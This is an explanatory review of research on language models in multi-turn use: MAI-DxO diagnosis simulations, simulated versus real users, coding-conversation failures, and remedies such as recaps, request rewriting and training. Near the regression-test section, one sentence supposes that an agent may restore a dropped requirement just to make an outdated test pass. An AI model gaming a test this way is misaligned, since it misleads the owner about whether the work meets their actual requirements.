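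*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the test built for it, which uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each simulated case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system or doctor can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

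A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a result consistent with the rest of the file, because answering "not available" would reveal which tests were irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which leaked the diagnosis. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct.

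MAI-DxO is one language model that plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks the tests that would best tell them apart, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

In a case from June 2025, a 63-year-old woman had trouble breathing and swollen legs, and scans showed thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. After three rounds of questions, the panel favored an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The level was normal, so the panel moved that theory to third place and put a rare blood-cell disorder called Erdheim–Chester disease first. It named the biopsy findings that would prove the new theory, and the biopsy showed them.

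The blood test did what a second look at the same conversation could not have done, because nothing said so far contained the antibody level. It lowered the probability of one theory without ruling it out. Suppose the panel had given IgG4-related disease a 60% chance, and that the test is high in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients with the alternatives. A normal result would then lower the chance to

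(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 25%

However, the Gatekeeper had invented both the antibody level and the biopsy findings, and it had access to the correct diagnosis when it did so. Invented results that have to be consistent with the case file presumably mislead less often than real ones, so the simulation may make outside information look more helpful than it is in a hospital.

### How accurate was it, and compared with whom?

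In the 2025 experiments, MAI-DxO ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The comparison group was 21 American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, who worked on the 56 newest cases without search engines or any other outside help. These are the average results, with costs based on American prices:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
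| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The plain o3 model could also ask questions and order tests, and it came within 4 points of the full panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the strongest model, the panel mainly saved money. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain was 11 points.

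One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the newer version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO reached 83% accuracy on the 304 journal cases. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web search. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

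The new comparison answers one objection to the earlier experiment by letting physicians look things up, as they can at work. The physicians with references did 14 points better than those without, which suggests that outside information helps people on these cases too. But the physicians were generalists, and specialists or teams would usually handle cases this difficult. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, and there the gap was 33 points instead of 47.

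IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, in the study's own data, much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, not only from the way it gathers information. The panel added to that improvement. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases.

### How much did the test results contribute?

The 2025 paper includes two variants that could help isolate the value of tests. One diagnoses from the opening sentences alone, and the other can ask questions but can't order tests. The difference between the questions-only variant and the full panel would be a good estimate of what test results add. The paper plots the variants on a chart of cost against accuracy but doesn't state the scores for these two.

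The scores it does state are mixed evidence that more testing helps. Models that ordered few tests got 30% to 50% of the cases right, and those that tested extensively got 70% to 79%. Nori and colleagues take this as a sign that gathering information remains crucial. But better models also tend to order more tests, so some of this difference would remain if every model received the same results. Comparing versions of the same system avoids that problem. MAI-DxO spent about twice as much without a budget as with one but gained only 2 points, so many of the additional tests evidently provided little useful information.

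Also, none of the five variants receives the complete case in a single message, so the study can't show whether models lose accuracy when medical facts arrive gradually, as they did in the sharded conversations. The study can't show how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person either, because every patient in the 304 cases was ill.

A study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to measuring how accuracy changes as facts come in. Researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses at three moments between a patient's arrival in the emergency department and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives one pair of figures, 67% correct or nearly correct for the model and 55% for physicians. Scores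 at all three moments could show how much the later information added, which this single pair can't. Microsoft now plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, according to Begeek.

### Comparison with running code

The checks differ in what they cost, what they can miss and how clear a failure is:

| Check | Cost and speed | What it covers | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program's tests | Often seconds, at almost no cost | Behaviour that a test exercises | An error, or a mismatch between the expected and actual result |
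| Automatic citation check | About a cent in search fees per reply, plus the judging model | Cited claims whose source will open | A verdict that matches people on about 88% of content decisions |
| Citation check by a person | Several minutes per claim | The same claims, plus sources behind a paywall if the person has access | A judgement on which two careful readers may differ |
| Medical tests | About $2,400 to $7,900 per simulated case, and up to days or weeks in real life | Diseases that someone thought to test for | A result that makes a diagnosis less likely |

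Running code gives the clearest signal, because a failed test shows exactly which case went wrong. A citation check can also point to a specific sentence in a source, but it may show that the claim goes slightly beyond what the source supports, and there is no fixed threshold for when that counts as an error.

Medical tests also give the system facts about the patient without showing whether the final diagnosis is right. This limit is easy to overlook in the simulation, where only the grading model judged the diagnosis, by comparing it with the published one after the case was over. A doctor with a real patient has to wait and see whether the treatment works.

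Cost also determines how often an answer can be checked. The language model behind MAI-DxO costs about 15 cents per case, so nearly all of the expense is in the medical tests. A coding agent can rerun its tests after every edit, but doctors can't repeat a biopsy each time the leading diagnosis changes, so it helps to choose each test based on the last result. Nori and colleagues tried this on the 56 newest cases. MAI-DxO was equally accurate (83.9%) whether it made one request at a time or could order up to three tests together, but making one request at a time reduced its average cost from $5,084 to $3,991.

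## Do the same effects appear with real users?

In most of the controlled experiments on conversation, a language model played the user. Real users can forget details, misread replies or give up, which should make their conversations harder for the model than simulated ones. But they can also notice errors and ask for corrections, which should help the model, so it isn't clear whether real conversations are harder or easier overall.

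### Simulated users and people on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played the user. Both groups worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information up front and pushed back less often when something went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds.

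People therefore leave more details for later than a simulated user does by default. This supports the basic idea of the sharded conversations, though their simulated user held back far more than most people would.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, using τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. That is much smaller than the drop in Intent-Eval when models received the task in pieces, but larger than the average drop from a rejected proposal. Using the same simulated user throughout an experiment avoids part of this problem, because any bias common to all the conversations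 cancels out.

A simulated user can also sound real but lack important abilities. *SWE-Together* (2026) builds its tests from real coding sessions, and people who read the transcripts couldn't reliably tell its simulated user from a real one. But the simulated user can't interrupt the agent, edit files or see the program's interface. In the salon program, it would miss a Monday booking that appeared only on the calendar screen.

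### Real coding conversations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied real users' conversations with chat models. They took the conversations about code from two public collections of about a million conversations each, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and split them by topic. This left 19,507 conversations with more than one turn, from which they sampled 378. A language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, judged whether each reply followed the user's instructions. People checked a fifth of its judgements and agreed with more than 85% of them.

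The researchers distinguished three patterns. In a linear conversation, each turn builds on the one before. In a star, the user asks separate questions about one central topic. In a tree, the conversation branches and the branches divide again.

| Pattern | Share of conversations (%) | At least one instruction not followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65.9 | 73.5 |
| Star | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Tree | 18.5 | 94.3 |

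The last column mostly reflects conversation length, because a single failure anywhere in a conversation is enough for it to count. Tree conversations were the longest, averaging 5.7 turns. Across all conversations, the models failed to follow 51.8% of instructions. If failures at that rate were independent, 77% of two-turn conversations and 97% of five-turn ones would contain at least one. So the 94.3% for the tree, which Zhang and colleagues call a high-risk pattern, could occur even if branching did no harm.

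The type of request made a clearer difference. The models failed on 46% of requests for information, 57% of requests for new code, and 62% of requests to fix bugs or reorganise code. When users questioned an earlier reply, the failure rate was 71%, though that figure comes from only 41 requests.

Bug fixes are the kind of smaller request on which models hallucinated less in HalluHard, but here the models did no better on them than on new code. The two results measure different things, since a fix that calls only real functions can still leave the bug in place. Users also ask for a fix only after something has gone wrong, so these requests mostly involve problems that have already proved difficult for the model.

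Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures cluster late because, in conversations with more than four turns, 27.3% of failures fell in the last fifth of the conversation and 16.5% in the first. But the last fifth may contain more turns than the first. If they calculated position by dividing the turn number by the total number of turns, a six-turn conversation has two turns in its last fifth and one in each of the others. An equal mix of conversations with five, six, seven and eight turns would have 27% of its turns in the last fifth and 15% in the first, so a constant failure rate would produce figures close to the published ones.

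Shorter conversations allow a fairer comparison because they all have a first and a second turn. The first turn accounted for 38.7% of failures and the second for 41.2%, so reliability barely declined. The researchers attributed only 46 of more than 650 failures to a forgotten earlier instruction, so forgetting was not a major cause either.

They also report that satisfaction declines as conversations get longer. DeepSeek-Reasoner, rather than the users, scored each reply from 1 to 5. As evidence for the decline, the researchers describe a change in what users asked for. Bug fixing made up 12% to 15% of requests in conversations of two to four turns, about 26% at five turns, 28% at six, and 71.4% at fourteen. The last figure equals 10 out of 14, so it may come from a single conversation. The published percentages imply that only 70 of the 378 conversations had more than four turns.

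### Are long conversations long because they went wrong?

People usually stop when they have what they need, so the conversations that continue are disproportionately the ones going badly. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each reply has an 80% chance of being right on an easy task and a 20% chance on a hard one. Suppose also that users stop at the first right answer and that earlier turns don't affect later ones.

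| Turn | Conversations still going (%) | Right answers at this turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 32 |
| 3 | 34 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 21 |

The success rate drops by more than half over four turns because most of the easy tasks end early and leave the hard ones, not because the conversation makes the model less reliable.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, tried to adjust for the user's skill and the complexity of the task. They analysed 20,969 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rating both. The most skilled users had at least one sign of failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Part of the reason is that they took on harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5 against 1.5. With complexity held constant, higher skill predicted more success. More turns still predicted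 less success when both skill and complexity were held constant.

This remains a correlation. Many conversations are long because the model happened to get the task wrong at first, which a complexity rating can't capture. Potts and Sudhof also count a conversation as a success only if it has no sign of failure, so longer conversations have more chances to fail, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

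An experiment could separate the two explanations by restarting some conversations, a comparison that HalluHard also lacked. Researchers would take real conversations that had reached, for example, turn six, and randomly choose half to continue as usual. In the other half, the same model would get the current request in a new conversation, with all the requirements that still apply and the latest version of the work. Random assignment would make the tasks equally hard on average in both groups, so better results after a restart would mean that the old transcript was making results worse.

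Users would have to be assigned at random to start over or continue, because those who choose to start over may be more skilled or have worse drafts than those who don't. Both groups would also need the same files. Otherwise, the experiment would mix the effect of the transcript with that of errors in the program.

### How often do users point out errors?

Many users leave without saying that anything was wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most of the conversations had only one turn, so there was no later message in which the user could complain. In conversations with several turns, users gave no overt sign in 50% of the failures.

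To see whether this still holds, Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-turn prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The second result means little, because users never saw the new answers and so could not object to them.

Developers who work with coding agents object far more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. The pushback figure is rough because the model that classified the messages matched human labels in only 79% of test cases. Even so, a simulated user who never objects does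 not represent these developers well.

The logs probably miss some of the worst sessions, because a developer who throws away all the agent's work never publishes the log. The average session in SWE-chat has a success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from the first release of SWE-chat. It found 16,118 breakdowns, defined as problems that the developer objected to or corrected. Only 9.3% of the breakdowns were visibly resolved. Of those, 91% were resolved after the developer pushed back, and 3% by the agent correcting itself.

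The 3% understates how often agents correct themselves, because it wouldn't include errors they fixed before the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in about 20% of resolved breakdowns that involved malformed commands or wrong file paths, probably because the computer reports such errors at once. This is consistent with execution feedback helping models more than a request to check again does.

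Command-line sessions were longer than sessions inside a code editor, with a median of 5 developer messages compared with 3, but they had fewer breakdowns per turn (0.051 compared with 0.132). The two groups used different agents for different work, so length may still cause breakdowns, but any such effect was not large enough to outweigh the other differences between the groups.

A session was also more likely to have a breakdown if the previous session on the same project had one (52% versus 34%). A new session normally starts without the old conversation, so self-conditioning on the old replies is an unlikely explanation. Errors left in the code, a difficult project or a demanding developer could explain the difference.

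Real users also seem to correct agents more often than they change their minds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements. New users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced ones in about 9%. Anthropic breaks interruptions down by user experience and task complexity but not by session length, so the data can't show whether long sessions need more correction per turn.

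### What does the user add or lose?

In *ChatBench* (2025), people answered test questions with the help of a chatbot. In some cases they did better than people working alone but worse than the chatbot alone. Accuracy scores can't show why they did worse than the chatbot. The person may have left out part of the question, the model may have answered a casually worded message less well, or the person may have rejected a right answer. To find out, someone would have to check each transcript to see whether the person gave the model the necessary facts, whether the model gave the right answer, and whether the person used it.

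People can also make up for a model's weaknesses. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that users did better with the AI than alone even on questions that the AI "could not solve" by itself, meaning that it got them right in no more than half of its attempts. The improvement was a little over half as large as on the other questions, on the scale of the study's statistical model. The paper takes this as evidence that users check the AI's answers and draw out better ones, but some users may have just copied a correct answer.

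The user's knowledge of the subject seems to matter most once something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices still succeeded at least partly in 60% of them, compared with about 80% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

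These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so the difference isn't just that experts choose easier tasks. But Claude inferred each user's expertise from the same transcript, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user whose session went badly for other reasons may have looked more like a novice.

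## How should an interaction be designed so that errors are corrected?

When a conversation goes wrong, the user can restate the requirements in the same conversation or in a new one. Software can do some of this automatically, and developers can train models to need less of it. Researchers have measured the effect of most of these remedies, though mainly on short tasks with simulated users.

### Repeating the requirements

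Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating the details on their four pass/fail tasks. In the first, the conversation runs as usual and ends with a recap, a final message that lists every detail. In the second, which they call "snowball", each message repeats all the earlier details along with the new one. These are the average scores of the two models they tried, both from 2024:

| How the user gives the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
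|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with running reminders | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Running reminders recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss relative to the original prompt and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers reported a benefit of 15% to 20%, which fits only GPT-4o. The recap recovered about half of each model's loss.

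Reminders also make the conversation longer. With eight pieces, the user's messages contain 36 pieces instead of 8. The recap adds less text, but the researchers call it unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. That is a problem for software that must insert the recap automatically, but less of one for a salon owner who has just watched the program accept a Monday booking and can send a recap then.

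### Why a new conversation works better than a recap

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the single message, although both contain the same details. Harder cases might explain the gap, since only conversations that went badly are still going by the time the recap is given.

This can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the conversations without a recap, and adding one raised the score by 17.5 points, so the recap corrected about 43% of those failures. When given the task in a single message, GPT-4o succeeds 90.9% of the time. To reach that average, it must succeed on at least 78% of the tasks that failed in conversation, even if it never fails on the rest. Starting a new conversation with a single message should therefore correct far more of these failures than a recap does.

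What differs is the rest of the transcript, which still contains the model's wrong answers. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, tested the effect of those answers directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, deleted all the model's earlier replies, and had the model write its last answer again. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in percent:

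| Task | Old replies kept | Old replies deleted | Whole task in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 16.8 | 54.5 | 82.2 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| Python functions | 74.4 | 79.9 | 84.8 |

The last column comes from the main experiment, where the scoring differed slightly, so it is only a rough upper limit. The gain in Python is 9 programs out of 164 and could be due to chance, but the other three gains are too large for that.

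Deleting the replies may help by removing both wrong assumptions and examples of the wrong format. The function-calling task requires bare calls, and a model that has already written four chatty replies is likely to write a fifth. Some of the increase from 16.8% to 54.5% may therefore come from removing the badly formatted examples rather than the wrong assumptions.

The benefit of deleting old replies also varies between experiments. When Li and colleagues made a similar edit, the average score in their conversations hardly changed. Deletion is therefore promising for some models and tasks, but it is not a general solution.

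The old replies are sometimes needed. If a user asks the model to fix a function, the function has to be in the transcript or in a file the model can open. A sensible compromise is to keep the current version of the work and drop the failed attempts that led to it. *Contextual Drag* found that models generally produced similar solutions even when the failed attempts were labelled as wrong, so labelling them is a poor substitute for dropping them.

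Deleting an agent's failed attempt from the history is safe only if the error is also gone from the files, as the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues showed. If the error is still there, the agent has to be told about it in the new conversation.

Laban and colleagues advise users to start over when a conversation goes badly, after asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far". They note that users of the coding tool Cursor already recommend opening new conversations often. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment behind it used lists of requirements that the researchers had prepared and checked. A list written by the model could leave out a requirement or include one of the model's own guesses, such as the 30-minute appointment.

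### Rewriting the conversation into one request

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* tested an automatic version of that step. A language model called the mediator reads the transcript and writes a single request in the user's voice. A second model, the assistant, receives only this request and answers it.

The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derives from examples. Each example pairs a conversation that failed with a prompt for the same task that worked. The researchers used five tasks per domain to derive the rules and excluded those tasks from the test. One rule is to collect the values the user gave and ignore the AI's replies. Another is to end with the original question unchanged.

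These are the average scores on code, database queries, function calls and arithmetic:

| Model | One piece per turn | After rewriting | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 |

(For GPT-5.2 with the original prompt, the paper gives an average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

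Rewriting recovered about 60% of the loss in all three models. GPT-5.2 improved most on function calls, from 35.6 to 76.2, and least on arithmetic, from 69.6 to 80.6.

A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7 and lowered its score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9. Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, reached 56.5. Asking the model to "summarise our conversation" therefore probably wouldn't help the salon owner much. Unlike the mediator's request, which covers only what the user wants, a summary also includes what the model said.

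The method adds a model call, and some delay, before every answer. The rules keep that call short. When the researchers gave the mediator the raw examples instead, accuracy was similar but the number of tokens rose 3.6-fold. The assistant never receives the conversation, so it can't detect if the mediator drops a requirement. The scores don't show this risk separately.

It is also unclear how well the rules would work elsewhere. They come from conversations with one kind of simulated user, who never changes their mind, on the same four types of task as the test. A mediator for the salon would also need a rule for requirements the owner has withdrawn.

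### Is misread intent the cause?

The researchers behind the mediator argue that models fail in conversation because they misread what the user wants, and not because they can't do the task. They split the probability of an answer R, given a conversation C, over the possible intentions I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a task it has understood, and the second is how well it works out the task from the conversation. Suppose that GPT-5.2 solves 91% of the tasks it understands and none of the others. To score 48.5%, it would have to understand the task in about 53% of conversations.

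They conclude from this that larger models and better training can't close the gap by themselves, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That is true in the early turns. But by the last turn, when the model writes its final answer, the sharded conversations contain every detail, and models given the same details in a single list do nearly as well as with the original prompt.

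The formula also assumes that once the model has identified the intention, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its answer. Laban and colleagues' results are evidence against this. Even after a recap that explicitly stated the whole task, GPT-4o did much worse than when it was given the same details in a new conversation.

Rewriting makes the request explicit and also hides the old replies from the model that answers, so the mediator's success doesn't show how much each change contributed. An experiment could separate the two by putting the rewritten request at the end of the old transcript and measuring how much of the gain remained.

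### Reminders for a newer model

Tack and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on their 100 database problems. For the first, they added the same sentence to every message after the opening one, asking the model to list all the conditions that apply before answering. The second, the "oracle recap", stated the current goal and every current condition. For the user who wrote only "I want the count", it repeated the three conditions that the customers had to meet.

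Both reminders helped. After two switches of task, the oracle recap raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole task came in one message. Accuracy with the recap stayed below 80% in every type of conversation. With only 100 problems, the remaining five-point gap is too small to show that the old transcript still lowered accuracy, but the pattern is the same as for GPT-4o.

Anyone can add the fixed sentence with almost no effort. The oracle recap is harder to reproduce because the researchers' software already had the right goal and conditions. A real application would have to keep its own list of these and update it whenever the user changed something, and any mistake in the list would be repeated at every turn.

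Some of the gain may also come from clearer wording rather than better memory, since the recap removes the ambiguity of such short messages. Owners can avoid this ambiguity by writing "count the customers who meet those three conditions" from the start.

### Asking before answering

Models that answer early tend to do badly, which suggests that they should ask for missing details first. *Talk2Code* (Yang, Xie and colleagues) tested how well 21 models do this, the newest from 2025. The benchmark has 2,664 conversations about programming tasks, written for six types of user, from a student outside computer science to a senior developer.

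In one version of the test, the model receives a finished conversation in which the user has already explained everything, and only has to write the code. In the other, it starts with the user's first request and has to find out the rest by asking. Llama-3.3-70B plays the user, with a personality to match, and the model has at most ten turns. These are the percentages of tests that the programs passed, first with the finished conversation and then when the model had to ask:

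| Model | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 → 41 | 61 → 45 | 57 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 → 34 | 63 → 40 | 53 → 40 |
| o1-mini | 59 → 38 | 63 → 42 | 59 → 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 → 44 | 63 → 49 | 59 → 49 |
| GLM-4-9B | 43 → 16 | 52 → 16 | 45 → 21 |

Every model did worse when it had to ask the user questions. For all 11 models with published scores for each group, the drop was at least as large with intermediate users as with novices, so inexperience doesn't explain most of the loss. Yang and colleagues emphasise the harm to novices, who did get the worst programs in most cases.

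These results show that models don't get all the information they need by asking, but not that asking is a mistake, because the benchmark has no version in which the model answers the first vague request straight away. GPT-4o scored 41% with novices, and it might have scored much lower by guessing. Estimating the value of questions would require testing all three versions on the same tasks.

Questions also have drawbacks. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a login page that checks a password, and the model asks about OAuth and JWT, two technical standards for handling logins. A novice can't answer that and may guess. In another example, the model keeps asking how to handle invalid symbols although the user has already shown that they understand the task. The closest measurement of how extra discussion affects accuracy is in Intent-Eval, where two harmless questions from the user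 lowered it by about 4 points. That figure may not apply when the model asks the questions.

A rough rule for when to ask follows from comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a wrong guess. If the model's guess is right with probability q, a wrong guess costs R minutes of rework and a question costs c minutes, asking pays when

(1 − q) × R > c

Suppose answering a question takes the owner one minute and a wrong guess wastes 20. The model should then ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. By this test, it should clearly ask about appointment length, but not about the colour of a button, which the owner can change in a moment.

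Telling a model to wait may not stop it from answering too soon. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec tried four ways to prevent early answers without training the model. One was a rule in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation), and another had the model first judge whether it was ready to answer. The other two used a judge to hold back early answers. All four brought marginal gains or made results worse. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such an instruction better.

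### Training models for conversation

Training helped the same models much more. Chen, Wu and Leskovec first trained them on conversations in which the assistant delays answering, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has all the information it needs. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on arithmetic conversations from 44.7% to 55.6%, but the model then tended to delay too often.

The second stage is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, so no stronger model has to supply the answers. The copy receives the whole task in one message, a format in which it does well, while the model in training receives the conversation. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each next word of the answer closer to the copy's.

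After both stages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.7% in conversation, about the same as the untrained model scored with all the pieces in one message (71.5%). The larger Phi-4 rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% in one message. Four of the five models also used 17% to 33% fewer tokens because they stopped writing long answers based on guesses. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, also improved in conversation, but its score with everything in one message fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

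These results are also evidence against the claim that training alone can't close the gap. The models recovered between 75% and 100% of their losses in arithmetic without any extra information about the user.

Zheng and colleagues also correct the replies in the middle of the conversation. At those turns, the copy reads the user's messages without the model's earlier replies, so the model learns to answer as if its mistakes weren't there. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over four tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.1% in conversation and fell from 79.3% to 78.6% on single prompts. Leaving out the correction of middle replies lowered the score by 4.5 points, so part of the benefit comes from correcting what the model writes before it has all the details.

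Neither method targets users who change their minds, although a small test by Chen, Wu and Leskovec found that Llama-3.1-8B did about as well when users corrected false values. Chen, Chen and colleagues, who built Intent-Eval, designed Intent-OPSD for that case. If the user rejects a proposed change, the copy reads the original task, and if the user accepts it, the copy reads the revised one. (This method, not the one in *Found in Conversation*, produced Gemma-4-26B's rise from 42% to 64% on database queries.) The table shows average scores over four models and all four types of conversation:

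| Domain | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 44.7 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Database queries | 30.7 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Arithmetic | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.4 |
| Python functions | 39.2 | 39.6 | 41.2 |

The average gain is 10.81 points, about half of it from function calls. Ordinary fine-tuning improves function calls nearly as much, which suggests that for this task the models mainly learned the required answer format. *Found in Conversation* reports that two models did better on function calls in conversation after training than they had on single prompts before training, and attributes this to the strict format. The gains in database queries and arithmetic are better evidence that the models learned to keep track of requirements.

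In Python, the gain is only 2 points. The researchers suggest that a program can fail for reasons unrelated to tracking requirements, such as faulty logic.

Intent-OPSD is also weakest after a rejected proposal, the problem that motivated it. Models trained with it averaged 38.6% in that case, slightly less than with ordinary fine-tuning (39.1%). On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 37.9% before training to 23.3% after.

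The salon owner can't use any of the three methods, because they require retraining the model behind a chat product. The trained models have at most 26 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the largest commercial models would gain.

### Keeping the old tests

Once a program exists, its owner also needs to know whether a change has broken something that used to work. A regression test checks for this by rerunning an old case after every change. Ma and colleagues used such tests over eight turns and found that even the strongest models caused considerable damage.

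An experiment could directly test whether seeing the results of old tests helps agents prevent damage. It would give two groups of agents the same series of requests and show the results to only one group. FeatureLoop comes closest, but its agents got extra attempts along with the failure reports.

How much old tests should help depends mostly on what happens after one fails. Suppose that each turn breaks a working program with probability e, that the tests catch a share d of the breakages, and that the agent immediately repairs a share s of those. The effective rate of breaking is then

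e × (1 − d × s)

With e = 0.05 and no later repairs, 40% of programs are broken after ten turns. If the tests catch 80% of breakages and the agent repairs half of those, the effective error rate per turn drops to 0.03 and the share of broken programs to 26%. Agents in FeatureLoop fixed only 13% of failed stages after a first report. With that repair rate and the same tests, 37% of programs are broken after ten turns.

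Regressions should be easier to correct than most faults in FeatureLoop, because a working version existed one turn earlier. If the agent saved that version, it can restore it and try the change again. This is an argument from how version control works, not a measured result.

The tests also have to change with the requirements. If the owner drops the deposit requirement and a test still checks for it, the test will fail on a correct program, and the agent may put the deposit back to make the test pass.

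### A worked session

The salon owner can apply most of this without special software. The steps below, each marked with its basis, cover a new booking program and then a legal question.

1. The owner writes down everything already decided and sends it in one message. They also ask the model to hold off on code until it has asked about anything that would change the program. *Basis: experiment for sending the details together. Inference for the request to ask first, since similar instructions did little for small models.*

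2. The model asks how long appointments last and whether one can start at the minute another ends. The owner answers, suggests a deposit, and then drops the idea. They ask the model to write one complete request that contains only what they have stated or accepted, and they correct it where it still has 30-minute appointments. *Basis: experiment for rewriting. Inference for doing it with a single instruction and a check by the owner, instead of a trained set of rules.*

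3. The owner opens a new conversation and pastes in the corrected request:

> Write a Python booking program for a hair salon with three stylists. Appointments last 45 minutes. Nobody can book a Monday. An appointment may start at the minute the previous one ends.

The request doesn't mention the deposit, because in Intent-Eval even a rejected proposal lowered accuracy when it appeared in a complete prompt. If the program already had code for deposits, the request would have to tell the model to remove it. *Basis: experiment for the new conversation and for leaving out the rejected idea. Inference for how to handle existing code.*

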